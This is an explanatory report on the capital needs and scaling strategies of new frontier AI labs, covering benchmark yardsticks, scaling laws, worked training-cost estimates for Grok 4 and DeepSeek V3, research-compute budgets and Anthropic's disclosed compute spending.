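# Capital needs and scaling strategies of new frontier AI labs

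## What a frontier model is and what a new lab must decide

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the best capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter to a landlord, find the bug in a program and explain a blood test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform many different tasks across different contexts.

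Only a few companies build frontier models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Newer organisations keep trying to join them. They need very large numbers of specialised chips, researchers whom the leaders also want to hire, and enough money to operate for the years before anyone can tell whether the attempt has worked.

### How a lab makes a model

A language model is a very long calculation with billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and a training program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the right word more likely. In reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

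Inference is running the trained model, whether for customers or inside the lab. Every chatbot reply requires it. More inference can also improve answers, because a model can write out intermediate steps before it replies. Bengio and colleagues credit this technique with large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured the effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model scored 35 on the company's index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Unlike the cost of pre-training, which the lab pays once, this extra cost recurs with every task.

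A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, such as 3.2 × 1.5. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one multiplication a second without stopping, they would need about 400 million years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset to pass that mark.

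FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed, and relates to FLOP as kilometres per hour relate to kilometres. Epoch AI calculates training compute from what the developer spends on the cluster (a large group of chips wired together to work on one job), how many FLOP/s a dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. The final training run, meaning the run or runs that produce the released model, uses only part of a lab's machines. Research compute is a broader term that also includes experiments, failed runs and the making of artificial training data.

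### A target that moves

A definition of the frontier based on a fixed number of FLOP soon becomes outdated as more models pass the threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses a similar threshold for regulation, set at 10²⁵ FLOP for models that may pose "systemic risks". In Epoch AI's median projection, about 30 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection is uncertain (the conservative and aggressive scenarios for 2027 give about 10 and 80), but the count rises steeply in every scenario.

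A relative measure holds up better. Epoch AI counts a model as near the largest training run if it used more than a tenth of that run's compute. In a typical year since 2010, about three notable models have met this test. The compute of the largest run has grown about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a record-setting model falls to about a tenth of the new record in eighteen months (4.6^1.5 ≈ 9.9), so a new lab that takes that long to match today's largest run would be using about a tenth of the record compute at that time.

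Compute is only a proxy for capability. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although larger training runs still help. Two models trained with the same compute can differ a lot in what they can do, so judging who is at the frontier requires measuring performance.

### Two yardsticks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 tests into one scale. Epoch AI works out how hard each test is from the scores of models tested on several of them, and a model gets a higher ECI by doing well on the harder tests.

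The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Version 5 uses nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under standard conditions and publishes a new version of the index when it changes the set of tests.

An ECI value has no natural unit, so it helps to see what one corresponds to. Epoch AI links the index to each test by a logistic curve, an S-shape that in its simplest form reads

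score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's ECI, D is the ECI at which a model would get half marks on that test, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. A small gap in ECI can mean a large gap in marks on the steep part of a curve and almost none at the flat ends. In a data table from Epoch AI, the small OpenAI model GPT-5 nano has an ECI of about 139 and solved 8% of a set of very hard maths problems called FrontierMath. GPT-5 mini, three points higher at about 142, solved 19% of them. The same GPT-5 mini scored 78% on an easier set of competition problems.

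Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index cannot be compared, because the tests change between versions. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with a score of 63. In October it ranked the newer Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58. The top score fell because Artificial Analysis had introduced harder tests. The earlier move to version 4.0 had a bigger effect, lowering the best models' scores from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported.

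A reader also cannot convert between versions by adding a constant, because the gaps between models change too. When version 5 replaced version 4.3, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) went from 3 points to 12. Someone who read both numbers as one series would wrongly conclude that open-weight developers had fallen much further behind in a month.

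There are decent reasons for these frequent changes. A test no longer separates the leading models once they get nearly everything right. Developers can also game a public test by tuning a model to its questions. In a September 2026 update, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private questions and dropped a science test called GPQA Diamond because it had become too easy. The company launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track progress over time.

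The ECI suits comparisons across years much better because it is designed to outlast any single test. Its scores are estimates from a statistical model that Epoch AI sometimes changes. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) describes a revision meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates. Refitting the statistical model can shift an old AI model's score even when the AI model itself hasn't changed, so it is safest to calculate differences between ECI values from the same edition.

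### Leaders and newcomers in late 2026

When version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index launched on 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed with 57. Artificial Analysis found that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places between them. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Google's new model was first with 59, nine points ahead of Meta's best model. Anthropic then retook the lead with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

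That six-point jump needs qualifying. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum effort setting, and that one step down the top models tie at 62. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leaders on all of these measures, but which of them is first depends on the week, the subject and the effort setting.

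A new lab is an organisation that began building general-purpose models after those leaders were established. Anthropic, the youngest of the three, was founded in 2021. By this definition, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, all started in 2023, are new labs, as are the American start-ups Safe Superintelligence (2024) and Thinking Machines Lab (2025). Meta is not a new lab, since it has run an AI research group for more than a decade.

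Some newcomers are close enough to win on individual tests. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 overall on version 5, 12 points behind the leader, but Artificial Analysis found that it scored higher than any other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Tom's Hardware notes that xAI's Grok 4.7 beat Gemini 4 Carbon on knowledge work. A claim that a new lab has "reached the frontier" can rest on one such result, so it means little unless the lab names the test, the date and the setting.

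### How fast to scale and how often to release

A new lab has to decide how fast to increase its computing power, and how early and how often to release the models it trains. People often treat these as one decision, partly because the word "gradual" fits both and partly because revenue from released products tends to pay for the next batch of chips. A lab with patient investors can buy chips without that revenue, so it can make the two decisions separately.

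| | Releases early and often | Releases late, rarely or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| **Increases computing fast** | xAI | No clear case among new labs |
| **Increases computing slowly or in steps** | DeepSeek | Safe Superintelligence |

xAI bought computing quickly and released often, while Safe Superintelligence began small and released nothing. If those were the only two cases, scaling pace and release pace would look like a single choice.

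DeepSeek is a counterexample. It drew worldwide attention with two models, V3 and R1, within about a month around the turn of 2025. Epoch AI counts them as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. A lab can evidently release several products from each large training run it pays for. How to classify DeepSeek is a matter of judgement, and its slow growth was not entirely its choice, since American export controls limited the chips it could buy.

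No new lab clearly occupies the top right-hand cell. A lab there would have frontier-sized bills and no customers to help pay them. That is a good financial reason for the cell to be empty, but not a technical obstacle. Established companies already do something similar with individual models. Tom's Hardware reported that Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first, with wider access to follow, and PYMNTS describes OpenAI restricting GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Both companies had the computing power and a finished model but limited who could use it.

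Three strategies recur among new labs. A scale-first lab buys or rents frontier-scale computing power before it has a competitive model or revenue. A stepwise lab trains increasingly large models, using the results or revenue from each to fund the next. A research-first lab spends on new methods before scaling up and has few or no products.

Gradual release is separate from gradual scaling. A lab releases gradually when it gives users successive models, or wider access to one model, in small steps. A scale-first lab could train one enormous model and then spend a year widening access to it. A stepwise lab could publish the weights of every model on the day it finishes training, which is about as abrupt as a release can be, because the lab can't recall the weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. An argument for scaling gradually, including a safety case, is therefore not an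 argument for releasing gradually, or vice versa.

### Cost, capital and commitments

The large sums quoted in discussions of AI labs often measure different things. The cost of a training run covers the electricity, staff time and share of the chips' working life that the run uses up. Capital is the money a lab must raise or spend before the run can start. A commitment is money the lab has promised to pay later, usually under a contract for future computing capacity and often whether or not it uses that capacity. For a taxi driver, the fuel and wear of one trip are a cost, the price of the car is capital, and the two years of rent left on a garage lease are a commitment.

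Suppose a cluster costs 100 units of money and lasts four years, and a training run occupies all of it for three months. The run uses a sixteenth of the cluster's life, so its hardware cost is 6.25 units. A lab that wants to own the cluster must still raise the full 100 units first.

Now suppose the lab rents the same cluster on a three-year contract at 35 units a year. The run costs somewhat more, 8.75 units, because the cluster's owner takes a margin. The lab needs far less capital at the start, but it commits to paying 105 units in total. If it gives up after one year, it still owes 70, whereas a lab that had bought its cluster could sell the chips at the second-hand price.

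Confusing these figures leads to errors of more than tenfold. One input to Epoch AI's projections, "investment in the largest training run", is defined as the up-front price of the chips, servers, switches and cables in the cluster, which is capital. In Epoch AI's median scenario, it reaches $200 billion in 2030. On the four-year assumption above, a reader who took this for the cost of one three-month run would overstate the hardware cost by a factor of sixteen.

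Commitments are the easiest of these sums to overlook because the money has not yet been spent. They can also remain due after the optimism that led to them has faded. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints and investment levels off, but companies still finish the clusters they had already started building. A new lab in that scenario could have a cheap model and cash in the bank and still fail if its promised payments came due before the customers arrived.

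## Estimating the cost of one training run

The cost of a training run depends on how much compute it uses, how quickly the chips perform that compute, and how much each chip costs per hour. Of these, compute varies most between runs. Labs have multiplied it year after year because larger runs have improved models fairly consistently.

### Why better models have needed more compute

In pre-training, researchers measure a model's error by its loss, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the word that comes next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the model's size, data and training compute.

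The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an ideal model, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many different words could follow "For dinner we had". The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text, and it shrinks as D grows. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these terms shrink.

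Larger models and longer texts both take more arithmetic. Training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it.

People usually call this the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it. Under an earlier scaling law, a lab with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but its data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests. A lab that splits its compute budget badly between model size and data therefore gets a less capable model for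 the same money.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) fitted the formula to C4, a public collection of web text. The fitted values are approximately 1.87 for E, 521 for A, 1,488 for B and 0.353 for both exponents. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For a run of that size, the formula gives a loss of 1.87 + 0.078 + 0.078, or about 2.02. Scaling up further can lower the loss by at most 0.156, because the loss cannot fall below E. The table below increases compute in tenfold steps and divides each increase equally between parameters and data.

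| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above E | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.156 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.046 | 0.023 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the remaining loss above E, so each successive reduction is smaller. Equal reductions therefore need ever larger multiples of compute. The first reduction of 0.052 takes 10 times the compute, and the second takes about 50 times as much as that. A third would bring the loss down to E, which no finite amount of compute can do.

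Researchers disagree on the exponent that determines how steeply compute needs rise as loss falls. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) relates loss directly to compute and reports an exponent of 0.093. It gives Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent as 0.154, based on different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. Halving the loss above E would take about 90 times as much compute with the higher exponent and about 1,700 times as much with the lower one.

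Differences of a few hundredths in loss correspond to visible differences in what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that a tenfold increase in compute has tended to improve performance by a predictable amount across many kinds of task, and that this pattern has held from small research models up to frontier systems. They warn that the pattern is only an observed regularity, which could stop holding at larger scales, and that it doesn't predict commercial value. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws.

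The formula also has limits as a forecasting tool. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla law became less accurate at predicting the loss of large runs from small ones as the gap in compute widened. A new lab can use the law to split a budget between parameters and data, but should be wary of using it to promise investors a particular result from a run a hundred times larger than its last.

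Many labs also deliberately depart from Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to optimal if the only aim is the lowest loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a smaller model on far more text than this ratio implies, because smaller models are cheaper to run. They get slightly less performance from their training compute but spend less on inference. This makes sense for a lab that expects millions of users, but not for one that plans to release nothing.

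### How reinforcement learning scales

The Chinchilla law covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning used to add little to the cost of a training run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1-Zero on V3 with 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of the pre-training compute. It also reports that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

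Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours finding out what this compute buys. They measured the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at maths problems that a checker marks as correct, and found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and R_max is the ceiling the method approaches as compute grows. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that delivers half of the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. If k is 1, a lab gets three quarters of the gain by using three times C_mid and nine tenths by using nine times C_mid, so any further compute can add at most the remaining tenth.

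The ceiling depends on the method, so a lab can't always make up for a poor method by spending more. In one experiment, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The researchers also found that some methods that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers these experiments, reports that a larger model matched a smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A lab that saves money on pre-training may therefore have to spend some of it on reinforcement learning.

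Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most labs with limited compute never get far enough to see the ceiling. Over the range they do see, a simpler formula fits about as well, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. The paper found that extrapolating to twice the compute was highly reliable in maths but less reliable in coding and planning. A lab planning a run ten times larger than its last one would have to extrapolate well beyond that range.

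### Whether better methods help small labs as much as large ones

Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute. If those savings were the same at every scale, a new lab could adopt the published methods and get their full benefit on a small cluster. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the savings depend on scale by comparing the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it began to replace in 2017.

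In experiments with small models, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. By contrast, smaller improvements to the transformer since 2017 reduced compute by about the same proportion at every scale tested. Together, all the changes whose effect didn't depend on scale reduced compute by less than a factor of 10.

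Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to a large training run typical of 2023 and estimate a total compute saving of about 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The move to transformers accounts for 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the savings multiply. For a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving could be only about 20-fold.

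The evidence for this is indirect. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures rest on a very long extrapolation, and small errors in the fitted exponents would change them a lot. The analysis also leaves out reinforcement learning and includes no experiments on better training data. Still, it suggests that a published saving measured at frontier scale may be much smaller on a new lab's own cluster. A method that works well at large scale may also look unremarkable in a small test, so a lab with little compute could discard it. Neither problem affects a new lab that can afford a frontier-sized run, since it gets the same savings as other labs at that scale.

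### The cost formula

Once a lab knows roughly how much compute it wants, it can work out the cost in a few steps. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is a chip's theoretical maximum FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the run achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Multiplying by 3600 converts FLOP per second to FLOP per hour.

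Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To estimate the cost, we assume Nvidia H100 chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 35% utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour.

1. Each chip achieves 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 3.46 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.
2. In an hour, it completes 3.46 × 10¹⁴ × 3600 ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.
3. The run needs 5 × 10²⁶ / 1.25 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 400 million chip-hours.
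4. At $2 each, those hours cost about $800 million.

On 100,000 chips, 400 million chip-hours take about 167 days. In this simple model, a lab with 10,000 chips would pay the same $800 million, but the run would last more than four and a half years. By then, its model would be far behind the frontier. With the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year, its size would roughly double even during the 167 days. A new lab therefore has to obtain a large cluster all at once and can't rent a small one for longer instead.

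Denain and Wu treat price and utilisation as uncertain. They assume that the price lies mostly between $1.50 and $3.00 and that utilisation in pre-training lies mostly between 15% and 35%. The table applies those ranges to Grok 4.

| Utilisation | Days on 100,000 chips | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 167 | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
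| 25% | 234 | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 15% | 390 | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion |

The most expensive case costs almost five times as much as the cheapest, for the same model. The low end of the utilisation range may be too pessimistic for xAI, because Denain and Wu chose it for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which the Chinese labs in their study used. The compute figure is also an estimate, so the true range is wider than the one in the table.

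The cost also depends on number format, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for training in 8-bit precision rather than the usual 16-bit. At the same utilisation, this would cut the estimate from $800 million to about $520 million. Cost estimates are therefore directly comparable only if they assume the same precision.

Reinforcement learning raises the cost because the model spends much of its time writing out attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, which suggests how little anyone outside the labs knows about it. If half of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and half to pre-training at 35%, the run would take about 900 million chip-hours and cost $1.8 billion, more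 than twice the simple estimate. On 100,000 chips, it would last over a year.

Comparing that duration with the release dates can reveal an error in the cost estimate even when every input looks reasonable. Grok 4 came out only about five months after Grok 3. For the $1.8 billion estimate to be right, xAI must have used many more than 100,000 chips or reused a good deal of work from Grok 3. If it did neither, its utilisation was above 10% or reinforcement learning took less than half of the compute.

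### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

In early 2025, many people heard that DeepSeek had built a model to rival the leading ones for under $6 million. The number comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which gives about 2.79 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of about $5.6 million.

DeepSeek published the chip-hours, so this estimate doesn't need the most uncertain steps of the formula. A figure in Khatri and colleagues' paper supports the estimate. If 100,000 chip-hours were 3.75% of the pre-training compute, pre-training took about 2.67 million chip-hours. This is slightly less than DeepSeek's total for the whole run, as expected, since pre-training is only part of the run.

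V3 cost much less to train than Grok 4 mainly because DeepSeek trained a good model with far less compute. At 35% utilisation and the same peak speed, V3's 2.79 million chip-hours come to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 used more than a hundred times as much. Both estimates assume $2 per chip-hour, so the difference in compute explains almost all of the gap between $5.6 million and $800 million.

The $5.6 million is a fair estimate of what renting the chips for that one run would have cost. It excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts, researchers' pay, data collection and the purchase of the cluster. It also excludes the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, which would have added only about $200,000 at the same rental price.

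Other figures for DeepSeek's models cover even less. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of fine-tuning V3 on another model's outputs at about $10,000 and say that V3's pre-training cost was not reported, apparently overlooking the figure in the V3 report. The figures of $10,000, $200,000 and $5.6 million can each accurately describe part of DeepSeek's work in this period, but none would cover a new lab's costs of developing a model from scratch.

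### How fast the cost has grown

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of the growth in these costs up to 2023. It counts a model as frontier if its training compute was among the ten largest when it was released, and it estimates costs in three ways.

Their preferred method charges each run for the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. They assumed that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, a factor of about 1.38 a year. By their formula, a chip that costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, loses about $12,900 in value a year, or roughly $1.50 for every hour of training.

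The second method multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting the same chips from a cloud company. It is simpler but tends to overstate what frontier developers pay, because most of them own their chips or negotiate private deals. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier and colleagues' summary of their study, reports that this method's estimates are on average about twice as high as the first method's. The third method adds the costs of experiments and staff. It needs so much information about each project that Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models.

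The choice of method affects the estimated costs much more than their growth rate. With the preferred method, the cost of a frontier run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. With rental prices, it grew 2.5-fold a year. The summary counts 45 models and the current version of the paper counts 41, but the growth rate is 2.4 in both. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost the researchers had to guess, raised the rate to about 3.

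The most expensive run in the study was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The run cost $40 million by the preferred method, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy, so the capital behind the run was about twenty times its cost. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists Epoch AI's estimates of $50,000 for GPT-2 and $2.1 million for GPT-3. The cost of training OpenAI's best model rose about 800-fold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

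More recent growth seems to have been faster. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives a rate of 3.5-fold a year since 2020, citing Epoch AI's trends page. The figure is second-hand, but it agrees with what is known about compute. If the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.38 times as much computing each year, the cost should grow by 4.6 / 1.38, or about 3.3-fold a year.

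Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, a training run would cost about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027 if costs grow 2.4-fold a year, and about $4.7 billion if they grow 3.5-fold. Grok 4 provides a rough test of the two rates. Its $800 million estimate is based on rental prices, so the preferred method would probably give around $400 million. For July 2025, when Grok 4 was released, the slower rate predicts about $310 million and the faster one about $740 million. Grok 4's adjusted figure is somewhat nearer the slower prediction, but it is too uncertain to rule out either rate.

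### Forecasts of the billion-dollar run

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues extended their cost trend and projected that a single run would cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027. They noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought developers would likely spend close to a billion dollars on one run in 2024.

Amodei's date looks too early, at least for OpenAI. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for all of OpenAI's 2024 models, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total, roughly a tenth of what the company spent on research compute that year. A rival could have spent more on a single run in 2024 without outsiders knowing, but OpenAI was the best-known lab and was well funded.

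The forecast by Cottier and colleagues has held up better. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that current frontier runs cost about $500 million each in compute and projected $1–10 billion for the next generation. If Grok 4 cost around $400 million by the preferred method, either growth rate would take the largest run past $1 billion during 2026. By rental cost, however, Grok 4 may have passed that mark in 2025, since six of the nine cases in the Grok 4 table above exceed it.

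*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) made what was probably the boldest forecast, that training runs could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if trends continued. The paper's own numbers don't quite support this. It put the cost of frontier systems in 2024 at hundreds of millions of dollars and the growth of spending at almost threefold a year. If spending tripled every year, the cost of a run would rise from $300 million in 2024 to about $220 billion in 2030. Even starting from $1 billion, it would reach only $729 billion. Over six years, the result is also very sensitive to the growth rate. If spending grew 2.4-fold a year, the cost would rise from $300 million to only about $57 billion.

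These forecasts have become harder to check because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't normally publish the training compute of their closed models. There is no well-established public estimate for the closed models that led the rankings in late 2026. Bengio and colleagues describe a general lack of public information about how companies develop their most advanced models. Grok 4, though more than a year old, is therefore still a better basis for a worked example than any of the models that have since topped the rankings.

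A new lab can avoid this problem by starting from its own budget. At $2 an hour and 35% utilisation, $100 million buys about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $1 billion buys about 6 × 10²⁶, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4. At 15% utilisation, $1 billion buys less than 3 × 10²⁶. An engineering team that can raise utilisation from 15% to 35% therefore adds more compute than a second billion dollars would at 15%.

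## Budgeting for experiments, data and specialist staff

Before the final training run, researchers have to find out which design, data and settings to use, mostly by training other models. A new lab that budgets only for the final run will therefore run out of money well before reaching it.

### The final run's share of research compute

AI companies rarely publish how they divide up their compute, but the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute in the documents for their January 2026 listings on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated how much of this spending went to final training runs and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

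They estimated the cost of each released model with the formula from the previous section. Because a company pays for a model's development months before its release, they compared each year of spending with the models released over a 12-month period starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025.

Chip prices, utilisation and some models' training compute are all uncertain, so Denain and Wu ran a simulation with 50,000 draws. Each draw took one price and one utilisation from the plausible ranges and applied them to every model, because they thought these depended more on the market and the period than on the model. This gives a wider error range than drawing separately for each model, since errors in price or utilisation can't cancel out across models.

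| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Final runs' share | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

Final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times larger than either of the others.

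The exact percentages are much less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the cost of training Hailuo 02, a video generator. Denain and Wu could only place that cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%. That figure is too low, because it leaves out Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments behind them. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used a third of the research compute, the share for the company's other models would be about 18%.

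Z.ai's listing document reports what the company paid outside providers for research compute, but not what it spent on its own research hardware. Its total spending on research compute is therefore somewhat higher than the reported figure, and the final runs' share of that total is probably lower than 12.3%.

These are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle while researchers fix errors or prepare the next test. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that took 10% of spending would account for about 18% of the FLOP.

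For budgeting, spending is the more useful measure. If final runs account for 9.6% to 22.6% of spending on research compute, the total is 4.4 to 10.4 times the cost of the final runs. A lab planning an $800 million final run, the simple estimate for Grok 4, would need $3.5–8.3 billion for research compute. This is a rough guide because the sample has only three companies. A lab that copies proven methods might need less, but Denain and Wu found only weak evidence of this, since MiniMax's share fits the idea and Z.ai's doesn't.

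### What the rest of the compute buys

Denain and Wu list experiments at various scales, synthetic data production, basic research and models that the company never releases. The experiments alone can cost more than the final run, even if each is small.

Suppose a final training run costs 100 units. The lab first tests 50 ideas in runs that cost 1 unit each, repeats the ten most promising at 10 units each, and tries two complete training recipes at 50 units each. These experiments cost 250 units, so the final run makes up 29% of the total. If the lab also trains one full-sized model that turns out too weak to release, the share falls to 22%, which is close to MiniMax's.

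A lab could save money by going straight from the cheapest tests to the final run, but small tests can mislead, as Khatri and colleagues found with reinforcement learning methods. At $2 per chip-hour, their 400,000 chip-hours of experiments would cost $800,000, about four times as much as the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

Synthetic data is text generated by one model to train another, such as worked solutions to maths problems. Producing it can cost more than training on it. Generating a token takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on it, because the model only has to make the prediction, but chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training. If utilisation is 10% for generation and 35% for training, a token costs about 17% more to generate than to train on, for models of the same size. If the lab discards half of the text because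 it contains mistakes, each usable token costs more than twice as much to produce as to train on.

### A leader's budget

Anthropic's accounts show what a frontier lab spends. The company filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

The table below comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The first three rows are Anthropic's figures. Tom's Hardware estimated the last two, because Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers.

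| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

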